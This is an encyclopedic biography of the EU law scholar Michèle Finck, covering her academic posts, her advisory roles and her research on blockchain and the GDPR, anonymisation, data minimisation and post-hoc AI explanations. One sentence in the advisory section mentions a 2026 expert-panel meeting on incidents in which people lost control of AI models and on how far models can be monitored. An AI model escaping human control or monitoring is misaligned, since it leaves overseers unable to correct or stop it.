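# Michèle Finck: career and work on European data and AI law

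## Education, academic posts and advisory roles

Michèle Finck is a scholar of European Union (EU) law who specialises in EU rules on data and artificial intelligence (AI). Since July 2021 she has held the Chair for Law and Artificial Intelligence at the University of Tübingen, where she also co-directs an institute for lawyers and computer scientists. Much of her earlier writing deals with blockchain, a digital ledger that many computers share and whose past entries are very hard to change. She wrote a study for the European Parliament on how blockchain fits with data protection law. In 2026 Oxford University Press published her commentary on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. That year, the European Commission also appointed her to a panel of experts that helps to enforce the Act.

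### The EU law in the background

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power in the treaties. Only the EU may legislate on a few matters, such as the customs union. In others, such as education, it may support what the states do but may not harmonise their laws. Most of the law in Finck's field concerns the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely across borders. Both the EU and the states may legislate there, but a state may do so only as far as the EU has not. Lawyers call the resulting loss of national power pre-emption. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU should act on a shared matter only if the states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do it better.

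An EU regulation applies as law in every member state without the need for a national statute. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to write the law that achieves it. The EU uses both for harmonisation, which means replacing differing national rules with a common one. Harmonisation is "maximum" when states may not add stricter rules of their own.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. It requires a legal ground for every use of this data and gives people rights over the data about them, including access and, in some cases, erasure. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties according to risk. It bans some uses of AI and allows others, such as assessing creditworthiness, only if the systems meet set requirements. It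 has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks.

### Studies and first posts

Finck studied law at King's College London and the Sorbonne in Paris, and took an LLM, a master's degree in law, at the European University Institute in Florence. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, gives these details in *Michèle Finck*, a short biography published while she worked in Munich. She then did a doctorate at Oxford, which she finished in 2015. She taught EU law at Keble College from 2013 and was a visiting researcher at New York University's law school in 2013–14.

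Oxford awarded Finck a doctorate in 2015 for a thesis titled *Above and below the surface: Two models of subnational autonomies in EU law*. By "subnational autonomies" she meant regional and local authorities and the rules they make. She observed that the treaties regulate the relation between the EU and its member states in detail but offer no comparable account of regions and cities, although EU law affects them constantly. She looked for that account in the case law of the Court of Justice and in the Commission's non-binding guidance. Her first book, *Subnational Authorities in EU Law* (2017), took up the same subject. Her supervisor was probably L. Fisher, because a library copy of the Oxford record lists that name beside Finck's without stating a role, and a doctoral thesis has only one author.

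Her articles from these years cover more subjects than her thesis. The University of Tübingen's *Publications* list includes pieces on local authorities in EU climate regulation (2014), votes for foreign residents in Luxembourg (2015), surrogacy leave (2015, with Betül Kas) and human dignity in court rulings on gay rights (2016). The first on the digital economy is a 2016 article, written with Sofia Ranchordás, about cities and the sharing economy.

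From 2015 to 2017 Finck was a fellow at the London School of Economics (LSE). The author's note to *Subnational Authorities in EU Law* lists her as both an LSE fellow and a lecturer at Keble College, Oxford. In 2017 she moved to Munich as a Senior Research Fellow at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, where she worked with Reto M. Hilty in the department for intellectual property and competition law. The CERRE biography lists the Keble and Max Planck posts as concurrent, and CPDP's *Michèle Finck*, a speaker's profile from the Brussels conference on computers, privacy and data protection, lists a fellowship at University College London (UCL) alongside the Max Planck post.

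Finck arrived in Munich the year before the GDPR began to apply, and her work shifted to data protection law and new technologies, above all blockchain and AI. In 2018 she published a book on the regulation of blockchain and co-edited the *Cambridge Handbook of the Law of the Sharing Economy*, which later came out in Korean. She then wrote articles on smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) and on copyright on blockchains. By 2020 she was also writing with computer scientists about how to put data protection principles into practice in software.

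She has held several visiting posts alongside her main ones. Coursalytics' *Michèle Finck*, an undated version of her biography written after her move to Tübingen, lists her as an affiliated fellow of UCL's Centre for Blockchain Technologies and a visiting professor at LUISS University in Rome. She also remained at the Max Planck Institute as an affiliated research fellow.

### The Tübingen chair

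Finck took up the chair on 1 July 2021. It is funded by the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which owns the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. *Endowed professorship for the law of artificial intelligence* lists a budget of €2,999,999 for July 2021 to September 2031. The foundation set up the chair to meet the challenges that self-learning AI and big data pose to "the value and legal system". In practice that means research on data law and data governance, which cover who may hold, share and use data and under what conditions. The foundation also asked for work on AI, sustainability and climate change.

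The original plan for the chair was five doctoral posts and one postdoctoral post, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Michèle Finck Appointed Professor of Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The institute also expected the chair to work closely with Tübingen's machine learning researchers and with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in the same city. By 2024 the team had four doctoral candidates and a postdoctoral researcher, according to the University of Tübingen's *Chair for Law and Artificial Intelligence*. Henrik Nolte was examining whether EU law protects patients well enough when AI-based medical devices are open to cyberattack. Bilge Kaan Güner was studying how the GDPR's principle of accountability can work in edge computing, where many devices and parties share the processing. In edge computing, devices near the user process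 data that would otherwise go to a distant data centre.

The environmental part of the brief also led to an article by Finck and Marie-Sophie Müller, another of the doctoral candidates, on how far EU law lets people access and use data to protect the environment. It received an honourable mention in the *Journal of Environmental Law*'s prize for the best article of 2023.

The postdoctoral post has since changed hands. Tommaso Fia, who joined in 2023 and worked on the meaning of "fairness" in EU data law, left in September 2025 for a lectureship at UCL. Teodora Groza came from Sciences Po in Paris in November 2025. According to the University of Tübingen's *News*, she wants to find out whether established legal ideas, such as fiduciary duty (the duty to act in another's interest) and legal personhood, can help align AI with human interests. Emmanouil Bougiakiotis followed in February 2026.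 He had worked at the Greek data protection authority and at the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate how they apply the GDPR. He studies the harms that large-scale data processing does to groups rather than to individuals.

The university has described Finck's chair as the first of its kind in Germany, which is the safer claim, and also as the first in Europe.

### The institute and the machine learning cluster

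The CZS Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Law is named after the Carl Zeiss Foundation (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung in German). Its funding runs from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2031. According to the University of Tübingen's *CZS – Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Law*, lawyers and computer scientists know that they depend on each other where AI is concerned, but they do research so differently that joint work is hard to start and harder to sustain. The institute was founded to give such work a permanent place.

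Finck's fellow directors appear to be Ulrike von Luxburg, a computer scientist, and Stefan Thomas, a law professor who heads the university's AI MEETS LAW platform. Finck's entry in the university's research directory lists the three as leaders of an untitled project that the Carl Zeiss Foundation is funding from 2024 to 2031, the same years as the institute.

Independent groups do much of the institute's own research. Kristof Meding, who leads the computational law group, trained in physics and machine learning, worked for the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, and passed the first German state examination in law. He explains in the University of Tübingen's *Computational Law Lab* that his group applies machine learning to legal material. One question it studies is whether programs that predict the outcome of court cases reason about law at all or merely pick up biases in their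 data. The group also studies how software can meet legal requirements. The GDPR and the AI Act call for fairness and transparency, but computer science has many competing definitions of both, and developers have to know which would satisfy the law.

Alina Wernick's group studies how AI and AI law affect society. The University of Tübingen's *Law, AI and Society* lists its concerns as surveillance, discrimination, imbalances of power and rules that nobody can enforce. Wernick came from the University of Helsinki, where she had led a project on the human rights risks of smart cities. She wrote her doctorate on patent law and open innovation under Reto Hilty, with whom Finck had worked in Munich.

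Finck is also a member of Tübingen's Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science" and sits on its steering committee. Clusters of Excellence are large research networks that the German federal and state governments fund through a national competition. This one develops machine learning for use in the sciences, so a lawyer is an unusual member. Her work connects to the cluster's through explainability, the question of how far people can understand why a model produced a given result. Von Luxburg called explainability a major research topic in Tübingen and said the AI Act had boosted it, according to the German science news service idw. She and Finck had already written about it together in 2022.

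The chair has run a summer school for doctoral students in the castle above the town each year since 2024. It ran from 13 to 17 May in 2024, from 12 to 16 May in 2025 and from 22 to 26 June in 2026. Students present their research and discuss it with each other and with invited scholars, who in 2026 included Orla Lynskey of UCL and Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden. The foundation states in *Summer School on Law and Artificial Intelligence* that it gave €30,000 for the 2026 school from a programme for its alumni. The organisers covered travel and lodging for all participants that year.

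In July 2025 the chair held a smaller workshop on the AI Act for early-career researchers, with four draft papers. Each participant had to present somebody else's draft, a rule the chair borrowed from Harvard Law School's Institute for Global Law & Policy. The first Tübingen Conference on AI and Law followed on 5 and 6 November 2025.

Finck has edited the sections on data protection and the digital single market in the *Oxford Encyclopedia of European Union Law* and joined the editorial board of the journal *Technology and Regulation*. She and Regina Ammicht Quinn represent Tübingen in the digital and technological change section of CIVIS, an alliance of European universities.

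### Advisory roles

Finck's first advisory posts came from her work on blockchain and data. She was a member of the EU Blockchain Observatory and Forum, which the European Commission launched in 2018 to monitor and report on the technology. She also worked on a briefing for the European Parliament, *Data flows, artificial intelligence and international trade*, which covers digital trade and the geopolitics of trade. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, lists the briefing on its page *Michèle Finck*. Apart from the blockchain study, the briefing is the clearest published evidence of her advice to the Parliament.

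She also sat on the Council of Europe's ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set up the committee in 2019 to examine whether an international legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The committee finished its work in 2021, and a successor negotiated the Council's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. Finck mentions her membership in her University of Tübingen biography but does not describe her part in the committee's work.

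In 2025 she joined the United Nations Working Group on Data Governance at all Levels. UN member states had called for such a group in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Its members come from governments, business, civil society, universities and international organisations. Their task is to make non-binding recommendations on common principles for data governance, how to make national data systems work together, and how to share the benefits of data more fairly between countries.

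Her newest appointment is to the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Commission announced its members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and also helps national authorities. It can alert the Office to systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and it advises on how to classify and test such models. The panel cannot sanction companies, but a finding of systemic risk may lead the Commission to demand safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, according to the university's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026).

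Members serve in a personal capacity for 24 months, a term the Commission can renew. They must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and must declare their interests publicly. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and the Commission lists Finck under Luxembourg. The Commission sought largely technical expertise, in areas such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and measuring computing power, so Finck, as a law professor, is in a minority. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, how far models can be monitored, and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

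The CZS Institute has its own seat on the Advisory Forum, a much larger body that advises the Commission on the whole AI Act, including technical standards. The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. Kristof Meding represents the institute on the forum. Finck serves on the panel as an individual and has kept her Tübingen chair.

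## Regions, cities, platforms and blockchains: who makes the rules

Finck's early work, beginning with her Oxford thesis, is about the place EU law gives to regions and cities, which make rules on matters such as building, taxis and energy. She later asked similar questions about technology: how much rule-making public authorities should leave to the companies that run online platforms, and who is accountable for a blockchain that nobody owns.

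The principle of subsidiarity is one of the few EU treaty rules that mention regions and cities. It tests whether the member states can handle a matter well enough themselves, and since 2009 the test has covered what they can do through their regional and local authorities as well as through central government. In her 2015 essay *Challenging the Subnational Dimension of the Principle of Subsidiarity*, Finck examined how the principle applies to these authorities. The treaty wording gives a city little protection. If the city can handle a matter, the EU has a reason to leave it to the member state, but the state may then take it away from the city.

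### Regions and cities as outsiders and insiders

In *Subnational Authorities in EU Law* (2017), Finck argues that EU law rests on two opposed narratives about who belongs to the legal order. She finds both in the treaties, legislation, court rulings and non-binding guidance. The book first covers the legal status of regions and cities and their role in today's EU, then sets out the two narratives.

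In the "outsider narrative", the legal order has two centres, the EU and the member states, and a region is an internal matter for its state. The rules on breaches of EU law reflect this view. If a region breaks EU law, the Commission takes the state to court, and the state cannot argue in its defence that its constitution puts the region in charge.

The "insider narrative" treats regions and cities as part of the EU legal order in their own right. In a 1989 ruling that fits this narrative, about building work on a football stadium in Milan, the Court of Justice held that the city itself had to apply an EU directive on public contracts rather than the conflicting Italian law. Because both narratives are in use, a city can have duties under EU law that override national statutes but no vote on the laws that create those duties.

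In her 2014 article, Finck used climate policy to argue that local authorities had become active regulators in their own right, both in cutting emissions and in adapting to a warmer climate. Legal scholars usually describe them as bodies that carry out national and EU rules, and the treaties do not provide for a regulatory role. Finck called the treaties the "surface" of EU law and looked for what local authorities were doing below it. For example, cities that joined the Covenant of Mayors, which the Commission launched in 2008, promised the Commission directly that they would cut emissions by more than the EU's 2020 target, whatever their national governments did.

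In 2019, Nikos Skoutaris reviewed the book in the *Common Market Law Review* and Josephine van Zeben reviewed it in the *European Law Review*.

In *Fragmentation as an agent of integration*, Finck (2018) argued that differing local rules need not pull the EU apart and can help to hold it together. She was responding to the worry that local rule-making breaks up the internal market, since a company that sells in every member state would rather deal with one rule than with hundreds. She borrowed from an American theory, "federalism as the new nationalism", whose supporters hold that power in the hands of states and cities can serve national ends. Her evidence came from the Court's decisions on free movement.

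In one such case, decided in 2004, the city of Bonn had banned a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other, because it considered the game an affront to human dignity. The ban kept out equipment and services from a British company, but the Court allowed it, even though other member states permitted the game. Bonn kept its rule by justifying it to an EU court under EU law. The argument is persuasive about loyalty to a common legal system, but less helpful to the company, which still has to find out what each city allows.

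### Platforms and co-regulation

Cities were among the first to deal with Uber and Airbnb, because they often license taxis and control the use of housing. In Barcelona, an association of taxi drivers sued Uber for operating without the licences its members needed. If Uber had merely put drivers and passengers in touch online, EU e-commerce law would have limited the permits that authorities could demand. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2017 that Uber provided a transport service, because the service would not have existed without its app and because Uber recruited non-professional drivers, capped fares and had some control over the quality of the cars and the drivers' conduct. The decision left the rules to the member states, and through them to the cities that issue licences.

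Finck commented on the judgment in the *Common Market Law Review* in 2018, focusing on how to tell an internet platform from a transport company. The distinction determines who may regulate but not how to regulate well, a question she took up the same year in an article on "digital co-regulation" as an EU legal framework for the platform economy.

Under co-regulation, a public authority sets the aims in law and companies work out the detailed rules. The authority then checks their work and can step in if it falls short. This differs from self-regulation, where companies choose the aims as well. The GDPR provides for a version of co-regulation in which an industry association may draft a code of conduct that turns the law's general principles into instructions for its trade. The data protection authority decides whether to approve the code, and a separate accredited body monitors the companies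 that sign up. Cloud computing firms wrote such a code with the Commission and the data protection authorities. The main reason to involve companies is that they know their own software far better than a regulator does. This also creates the main danger, because the regulator may depend on them for the information it needs to check their work.

### A request to erase a blockchain entry

Unlike a platform, a public blockchain such as Bitcoin is not run by a company, and anyone may add entries or keep a copy. Developers suggest changes to the software, and the people who run the computers decide whether to adopt them, along with coin owners on some blockchains. In *Blockchain Regulation and Governance in Europe* (2018), Finck treated blockchain both as a technology that states can regulate and as one that regulates its users, since the software determines what they can do.

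She worked out the consequences for data protection in *Blockchain and the General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), a study for the European Parliamentary Research Service. To see the main problems, suppose Anna sold some Bitcoin years ago and now wants the record of the sale erased. The ledger identifies her only by her public key, a string of characters that works rather like an account number, but an exchange where she had an account can link the key to her name. The record therefore probably counts as her personal data.

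#### Whom Anna can ask

Anna has to address her request to the controller, the person or body that decides why and how her data are processed. The Court of Justice reads this definition broadly. In 2018 it held that a German school that ran a Facebook page was a controller jointly with Facebook, because the page enabled Facebook to place cookies on visitors' devices. A month later it held that the Jehovah's Witnesses were joint controllers of the notes their members made when preaching from door to door. Organising and encouraging the preaching was enough to make the community a controller. Finck found that, in practice, deciding why data are processed had come to matter far more than deciding how when courts identify the controller.

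Several groups of people could be controllers of Anna's entry:

- **Developers** are the least likely. They propose updates, but others decide whether to install them.
- **Miners** group transactions into new blocks and earn coins for it. They choose their own hardware and software, but have no part in the reason for Anna's sale. The French data protection authority, CNIL, concluded in 2018 that they were not controllers, and Finck also thought it unlikely that they were.
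- **Nodes** are the computers that store the ledger and check new blocks. Legal scholars disagreed about them. Mario Martini and Quirin Weinzierl regarded each node as a controller, because it pursues a purpose of its own by taking part in the network.
- **Users** had the most support in the literature. The man who bought Anna's Bitcoin had his own reason for the purchase and chose to make it on this blockchain, so he is probably a controller of her data.

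The buyer cannot erase anything. If he and the others are joint controllers, they may agree on who handles requests, but Anna can ignore the agreement and exercise her rights against any of them. Each is also liable for all of any damage, although whoever pays can recover part of it from the rest. The Court said in its 2014 Google Spain judgment that a controller must act within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which might excuse the buyer. Finck pointed out that this makes sense only if another controller can do what he cannot; if he is the only controller, nobody has to comply.

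In late July 2019, the Court narrowed the problem slightly by holding that the operator of a website with a Facebook "Like" button is a joint controller for collecting data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook does with them later. By that reasoning, Anna's buyer might be responsible for sending the transaction but not for the years of storage that followed.

Anna may even be a controller of her own data, since she signed the transaction and had her own purpose. *Data subjects as data controllers*, an article Finck co-wrote in 2019, reports that CNIL's guidance pointed in that direction. Finck objected that the idea burdens people with duties in a system they are unlikely to understand, when the GDPR exists to protect them from more powerful parties.

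#### What it would mean to erase it

Suppose Anna finds a controller willing to help. Her right to erasure applies, for example, when the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose, but the GDPR does not define "erasure". In Google Spain, the Court found it enough for a search engine to remove links, even though the newspaper page stayed online. The Austrian authority accepted in 2018 that a company may make data anonymous instead of deleting them, and the British authority had long accepted that data could be "put beyond use". Yet in a 2017 case about exam scripts, the Court equated "erased" with "destroyed". That case did not depend on the right to erasure, so Finck was unsure how much importance to give the remark.

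Destroying data is close to impossible on Bitcoin. Each block is tied to the one before it, so changing an old entry would require most of the network to take the chain apart and rebuild it. Finck considered several substitutes for destruction. If the data are encrypted, destroying the key could make them unreadable. "Pruning" removes old data from a node, but the node keeps enough to reconstruct them. Programmers have also built blockchains that permit later edits, though an ordinary database may then work just as well.

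The technical fix would also have to reach every copy, and a public blockchain has no manager who can order that. But the GDPR only requires a controller who has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about an erasure request, not to ensure that they erase the data. Finck suggested that people like Anna might do better to approach the websites that let the public search a blockchain, much as the claimant in Google Spain went to Google rather than to the newspaper.

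#### What Finck recommended

Finck concluded that blockchains as a whole can't be called compliant or non-compliant with the GDPR, because compliance depends on how each one works and who runs it. A "permissioned" blockchain, where an authority decides who may take part, is more likely to comply because the participants know each other and can settle their duties by contract.

Finck saw no need to change the GDPR. She first proposed guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and listed 18 questions for it to answer, including whether destroying a key counts as erasure and whether a person needs a minimum level of influence to be a controller. She also recommended codes of conduct and certificates, which would bring co-regulation to blockchain, and EU funding for research on ledgers designed to comply with the GDPR. She wanted all three because guidance cannot remove technical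 obstacles.

### The case against too many controllers

In the study, Finck described the broad reading of "controller" and asked the authorities to clarify it. Two years later, Finck (2021) criticized that reading in *Cobwebs of control*, arguing that courts and regulators had lowered the threshold so far that merely enabling someone else's processing was enough. People with no access to the data or the software handling it had become controllers, even though they cannot tell Anna what happens to her data, redesign the system or carry out her requests.

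Finck argued that the broad reading does not deliver the complete protection that the Court wants and makes the law less effective. She rejected its underlying assumption that people are better protected when more parties are responsible. That assumption has some merit, since a firm that answers for its partners' conduct has a reason to choose them carefully.

As in her 2017 book, she identified two "imaginations" in the same body of law. In the less dominant one, a controller has real influence over the technology and organisation of the processing. On that basis, she proposed that nobody should be a controller without at least a minimum of influence over the means.

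The test would free the owner of a small Facebook page from duties that only Facebook can perform. On Bitcoin, however, the buyer, the miners and the individual nodes each have so little influence that all of them might fall below the threshold, which would leave Anna with nobody to ask.

### What the data protection authorities decided

The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on blockchain in April 2025 and the final version on 7 July 2026, seven years after Finck had called for them. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) supports her views on several points. Compliance depends on the individual blockchain, and organisations should prefer permissioned ones. If they have good reason not to use a permissioned one, they should consider whether they need a blockchain at all. The EDPB also agrees that personal data remain personal data when they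 are encrypted or hashed, meaning converted into a short code that lets people check the data without revealing them.

The EDPB's view of who counts as a controller goes part of the way towards Finck's 2021 position. Nodes that only run technical checks might not be controllers. They may become controllers when they have a "decisive influence" on the purposes and essential means of the processing, for instance by choosing which transactions go into the next block or by agreeing to change the protocol. This test requires more than merely enabling the processing, but it could still cover some miners, whom Finck in 2019 thought unlikely to qualify. In such cases the EDPB strongly encourages nodes to form a consortium or other legal entity, which would then be the controller. This seems impractical for Bitcoin, which is run by thousands of strangers.

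Finck and the EDPB disagree most clearly about people who are responsible for duties they cannot carry out. Finck had asked whether responsibility should depend on control. The EDPB replies that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked" to excuse a breach, and that anyone who cannot meet the GDPR's requirements with a blockchain should use something else.

The guidelines also settle much of the argument about erasure. A controller may anonymise the data instead of deleting them, as the Austrian authority had accepted. This works only if the blockchain entry does not identify the person directly and the controller erases any other information that could reasonably be used to identify them. Destroying an encryption key gives weaker protection, because someone may later break the encryption or may already have copied the key. The EDPB therefore advises against putting even encrypted or hashed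 personal data on a blockchain. A controller can sometimes correct an error by adding an entry that cancels the first.

During the consultation, critics objected that the draft would "ban Bitcoin" or undermine decentralisation. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani, who cited Finck's study in their response, argued that the draft did not reflect how blockchains operate. They objected especially to the suggestion that an organisation might have to delete an entire blockchain to honour one person's request. The EDPB (2026) attributed most of the criticism to misunderstandings of the GDPR or to matters outside its remit, and rejected decentralisation as a reason to exempt public blockchains. Most of its changes clarified terms. Under the final text, deleting the whole blockchain may still be necessary if nobody planned for erasure at the start.

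Under these guidelines, Anna's best option is to ask the exchange to delete its records. If they are the only link between her name and her public key, deleting them could make the entry anonymous. The exchange may have to refuse at first, because EU rules against money laundering require it to keep customers' details for at least five years after they leave. If the records have leaked in the meantime, deleting the exchange's copy will not be enough.

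## Personal data, data minimisation and explanations of automated decisions

Anna's Bitcoin record probably counted as personal data because an exchange could link her public key to her name. In a 2020 article, Finck and the computer scientist Frank Pallas examined when such a link is enough to make data personal. She then worked with other computer scientists to study the legal requirements that organisations use no more personal data than they need and that they explain the decisions their software makes about people.

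### When data stop being personal

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Pseudonymised data, in which the controller has replaced names with codes but separately keeps the information needed to reverse this, are harder to classify. According to recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if the controller "or another person" has means of identifying them that are reasonably likely to be used. Factors in judging that likelihood include cost, time and available technology.

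Finck and Pallas (2020), in *They who must not be identified*, read the recital as a test of risk, under which data can be anonymous even if a small chance of identification remains. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, had been stricter. In 2014 it wrote that anonymisation should be as permanent as erasure, and that a dataset stays personal while the controller keeps the original data. On that view, a hospital could hardly publish anonymous data for research, since it needs to keep its patients' records to treat them. Finck and Pallas considered zero risk unattainable, citing research suggesting that 15 demographic facts could single out 99.98% of the people in a US state.

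Suppose a shop hashes its customers' phone numbers and sends the hashes, with a list of purchases, to a market research firm. The firm can't reverse a good hash function, but it can hash every possible phone number and look for matches. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and with a fast hash function an ordinary graphics card can try them all within a minute. The hashes are therefore personal data. The shop can block this attack by mixing a secret key into each hash, but the purchases may still identify people, because anyone with a customer's bank statements can match the dates and amounts. Finck and Pallas call this content-based re-identification, to distinguish it from re-identification through the identifier itself.

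Whether the data are personal for the firm when only the shop has the key depends on whose ability to identify people counts. In its 2016 *Breyer* judgment, the Court of Justice held that dynamic IP addresses were personal data for the German government, which ran the websites, even though only internet providers could name the visitors, because the government could legally obtain those names after a cyberattack. Finck and Pallas thought the judgment left open whether the test is if the holder of the data can identify someone or if anyone can.

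The Court largely answered this question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes that only the Board could trace back to the people who wrote them. The Court held that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The Board could identify them, so it should have told them in advance that Deloitte might receive their comments.

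By that reasoning, the market research firm may hold anonymous data if it cannot get the key and the purchases do not identify anyone. The shop still holds personal data and must tell its customers about the firm. The judgment supports Finck and Pallas on risk but qualifies their statement that pseudonymised data remain personal data. They had asked regulators to clarify whether separating the code from the key could ever be enough. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding the recipient's point of view to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

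### How much data a recommender needs

Under purpose limitation, a controller must state why it is collecting personal data before it starts, and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the stated purpose. A debt collector plainly needs a debtor's name. It is much less clear what data are "necessary" for a film website, which can recommend films without knowing anything about the viewer and collects ratings only to improve its recommendations.

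In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020), Biega, Potash, Finck and two co-authors proposed judging whether personal data are necessary by their effect on a system's performance. "Global" minimisation uses the smallest number of ratings per person that keeps the average loss of quality, compared with using all the ratings, within a set threshold. "Per-user" minimisation requires the loss to stay within that threshold for every user.

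They tested this on about 2,500 users of the film site MovieLens, who had given some 170,000 ratings, and checked the results on ratings of places from Google. The system had the full histories of 70% of the users. For the other 30% it saw between one and 100 ratings each and had to predict others that the researchers had held back. They compared two algorithms:

- k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) finds the 30 most similar users who have rated a film and averages their ratings, giving more weight to the closest.
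- SVD describes every user and every film by 30 learned numbers. It predicts a rating from how well the two sets match and from how generously the user and the film's other viewers tend to rate.

The table gives the root mean square error when the researchers chose the visible ratings at random. This is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and real ratings. Ratings run from 0.5 to 5.

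| Ratings seen per user | Share withheld | k-NN error | SVD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| Up to 100 | 6% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

SVD's error rose by only 0.025 with 90% of a person's ratings withheld, and the quality of its top ten recommendations barely changed. The choice of ratings also mattered. k-NN did better with a person's ratings of widely watched films than with a random selection. SVD got worse as it received more ratings of a person's least favourite films, probably because these didn't represent that person's overall taste.

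These losses look small partly because 61% of ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, so even a crude guess is rarely far off. The system had also learned from the complete histories of most users. The experiment therefore shows how little data a new user needs to provide, but it is weaker evidence about the minimum a company needs to hold in total.

The averages also hid large losses for some users, and Biega and colleagues could not predict well which users these would be. Six characteristics, including how many films people had rated and how similar they were to other users, explained at most about 10% of the variation for k-NN and 40% for SVD. The researchers feared that members of minorities might have to give up more data to get equally good recommendations, but they did not test this. They also found that k-NN users with the lowest initial error tended to lose the most, and took this as a sign that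 minimisation harms badly served users. But a low error means that the system had served those users well, so the finding seems to suggest the opposite.

Both methods in the experiment were already old in 2020, and large services have since come to rely on neural networks. Whether to protect the average user or each user is still an open question.

### What the two principles can and cannot limit

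In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) responded to commentators who thought big data had made both principles obsolete. They found that one half of purpose limitation, the duty to specify a purpose, does little to restrain companies. Regulators reject "improving user experience" as too vague, but "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely pass. A company with good lawyers can therefore word its purpose more specifically and collect much the same data. The other half, the ban on incompatible reuse, is stricter. For example, a shop that asks for an address for billing cannot use it to recommend products based on location. Companies often get around this ban by asking for consent, which Biega and Finck thought was rarely informed or freely given.

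They divided data minimisation into its three legal requirements. Relevance rules out data with no bearing on the purpose, such as a date of birth for shopping recommendations. Necessity rules out data beyond the minimum needed for that purpose. Adequacy can require a controller to collect more data, for instance when a model works badly for a group that is rare in its training data. The GDPR does not rank minimisation above fairness or accuracy, so the controller has to balance them case by case.

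Biega and Finck acknowledged that tying necessity to performance also creates a bad incentive. A company that wants more data could choose an algorithm that needs more, and its users would give up more data for worse recommendations. An outsider would struggle to prove that less data would have worked as well. Performance is also the wrong measure for people who rate films to keep a record of what they have seen, because they want the site to store everything.

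Biega and Finck wanted the EDPB to issue concrete guidance, which lawyers and engineers in each firm would then work out in detail. In the meantime, they recommended that companies apply techniques developers already use for other reasons, such as dropping features that do not improve a model or keeping only recent ratings, to stored data as well as new data. For the longer term, they called for mathematical definitions of the principles and ways to audit compliance, but doubted that anyone could fully automate a legal test that depends so much on context.

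The Court has since enforced minimisation without such mathematics. In October 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, it ruled that Meta may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. In January 2025 it ruled that a French railway company did not need to know whether customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them tickets. Both cases involved clear excess, and neither ruling settles how many ratings a film website may keep.

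### Mr Smith's refused loan

Suppose a bank's software refuses Mr Smith a loan. The model turns dozens of facts about him into a decision in a way too complicated for anyone to follow. A separate algorithm can then produce a post-hoc explanation. LIME runs many slightly altered versions of his data through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, to estimate which facts mattered most in cases close to his. SHAP takes the difference between his score and the average score of a reference group, and divides it among his characteristics. Either might show that his low income contributed to the refusal. Counterfactual methods search for a similar applicant whom the model would accept, and might show that Mr Smith would have got the loan if he had earned €10,000 more.

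In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg argued that such explanations cannot fulfil their legal purpose.

The argument begins with the purpose of explanations. Lawmakers hoped they would help people trust a system, contest a decision or do better next time, and a false explanation is no use for any of these.

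The next premise is that the party giving an explanation may not share the interests of the person receiving it. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer and the doctors who use it both gain from an honest account of its mistakes, which Bordt and colleagues call a cooperative context. Mr Smith's context is adversarial because he may want to prove discrimination, and the bank has a strong incentive to choose an explanation that gives him nothing he could use to do so.

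The bank can do this without lying, because a complicated model's decision has no single true reason. For example, if the model refuses only people who have both a low income and a certain postcode, a change in either would have got Mr Smith the loan. The bank can truthfully mention his income and leave out the postcode, which might have pointed to ethnic discrimination. When dozens of facts interact, the bank has far more explanations to choose from.

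#### What the demonstrations showed

Bordt and colleagues ran their demonstrations on small public tabular datasets, with models that were standard at the time. They did not study the large language models that now dominate AI.

Bordt and colleagues first varied the explanation method, using four methods to explain the same prediction about one person's income. The model that made the prediction was right 87% of the time. SHAP gave a large role to age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method that can also rank features, put capital gains first. They argued that any difference in what the methods measure supports their point, because the bank chooses what to measure.

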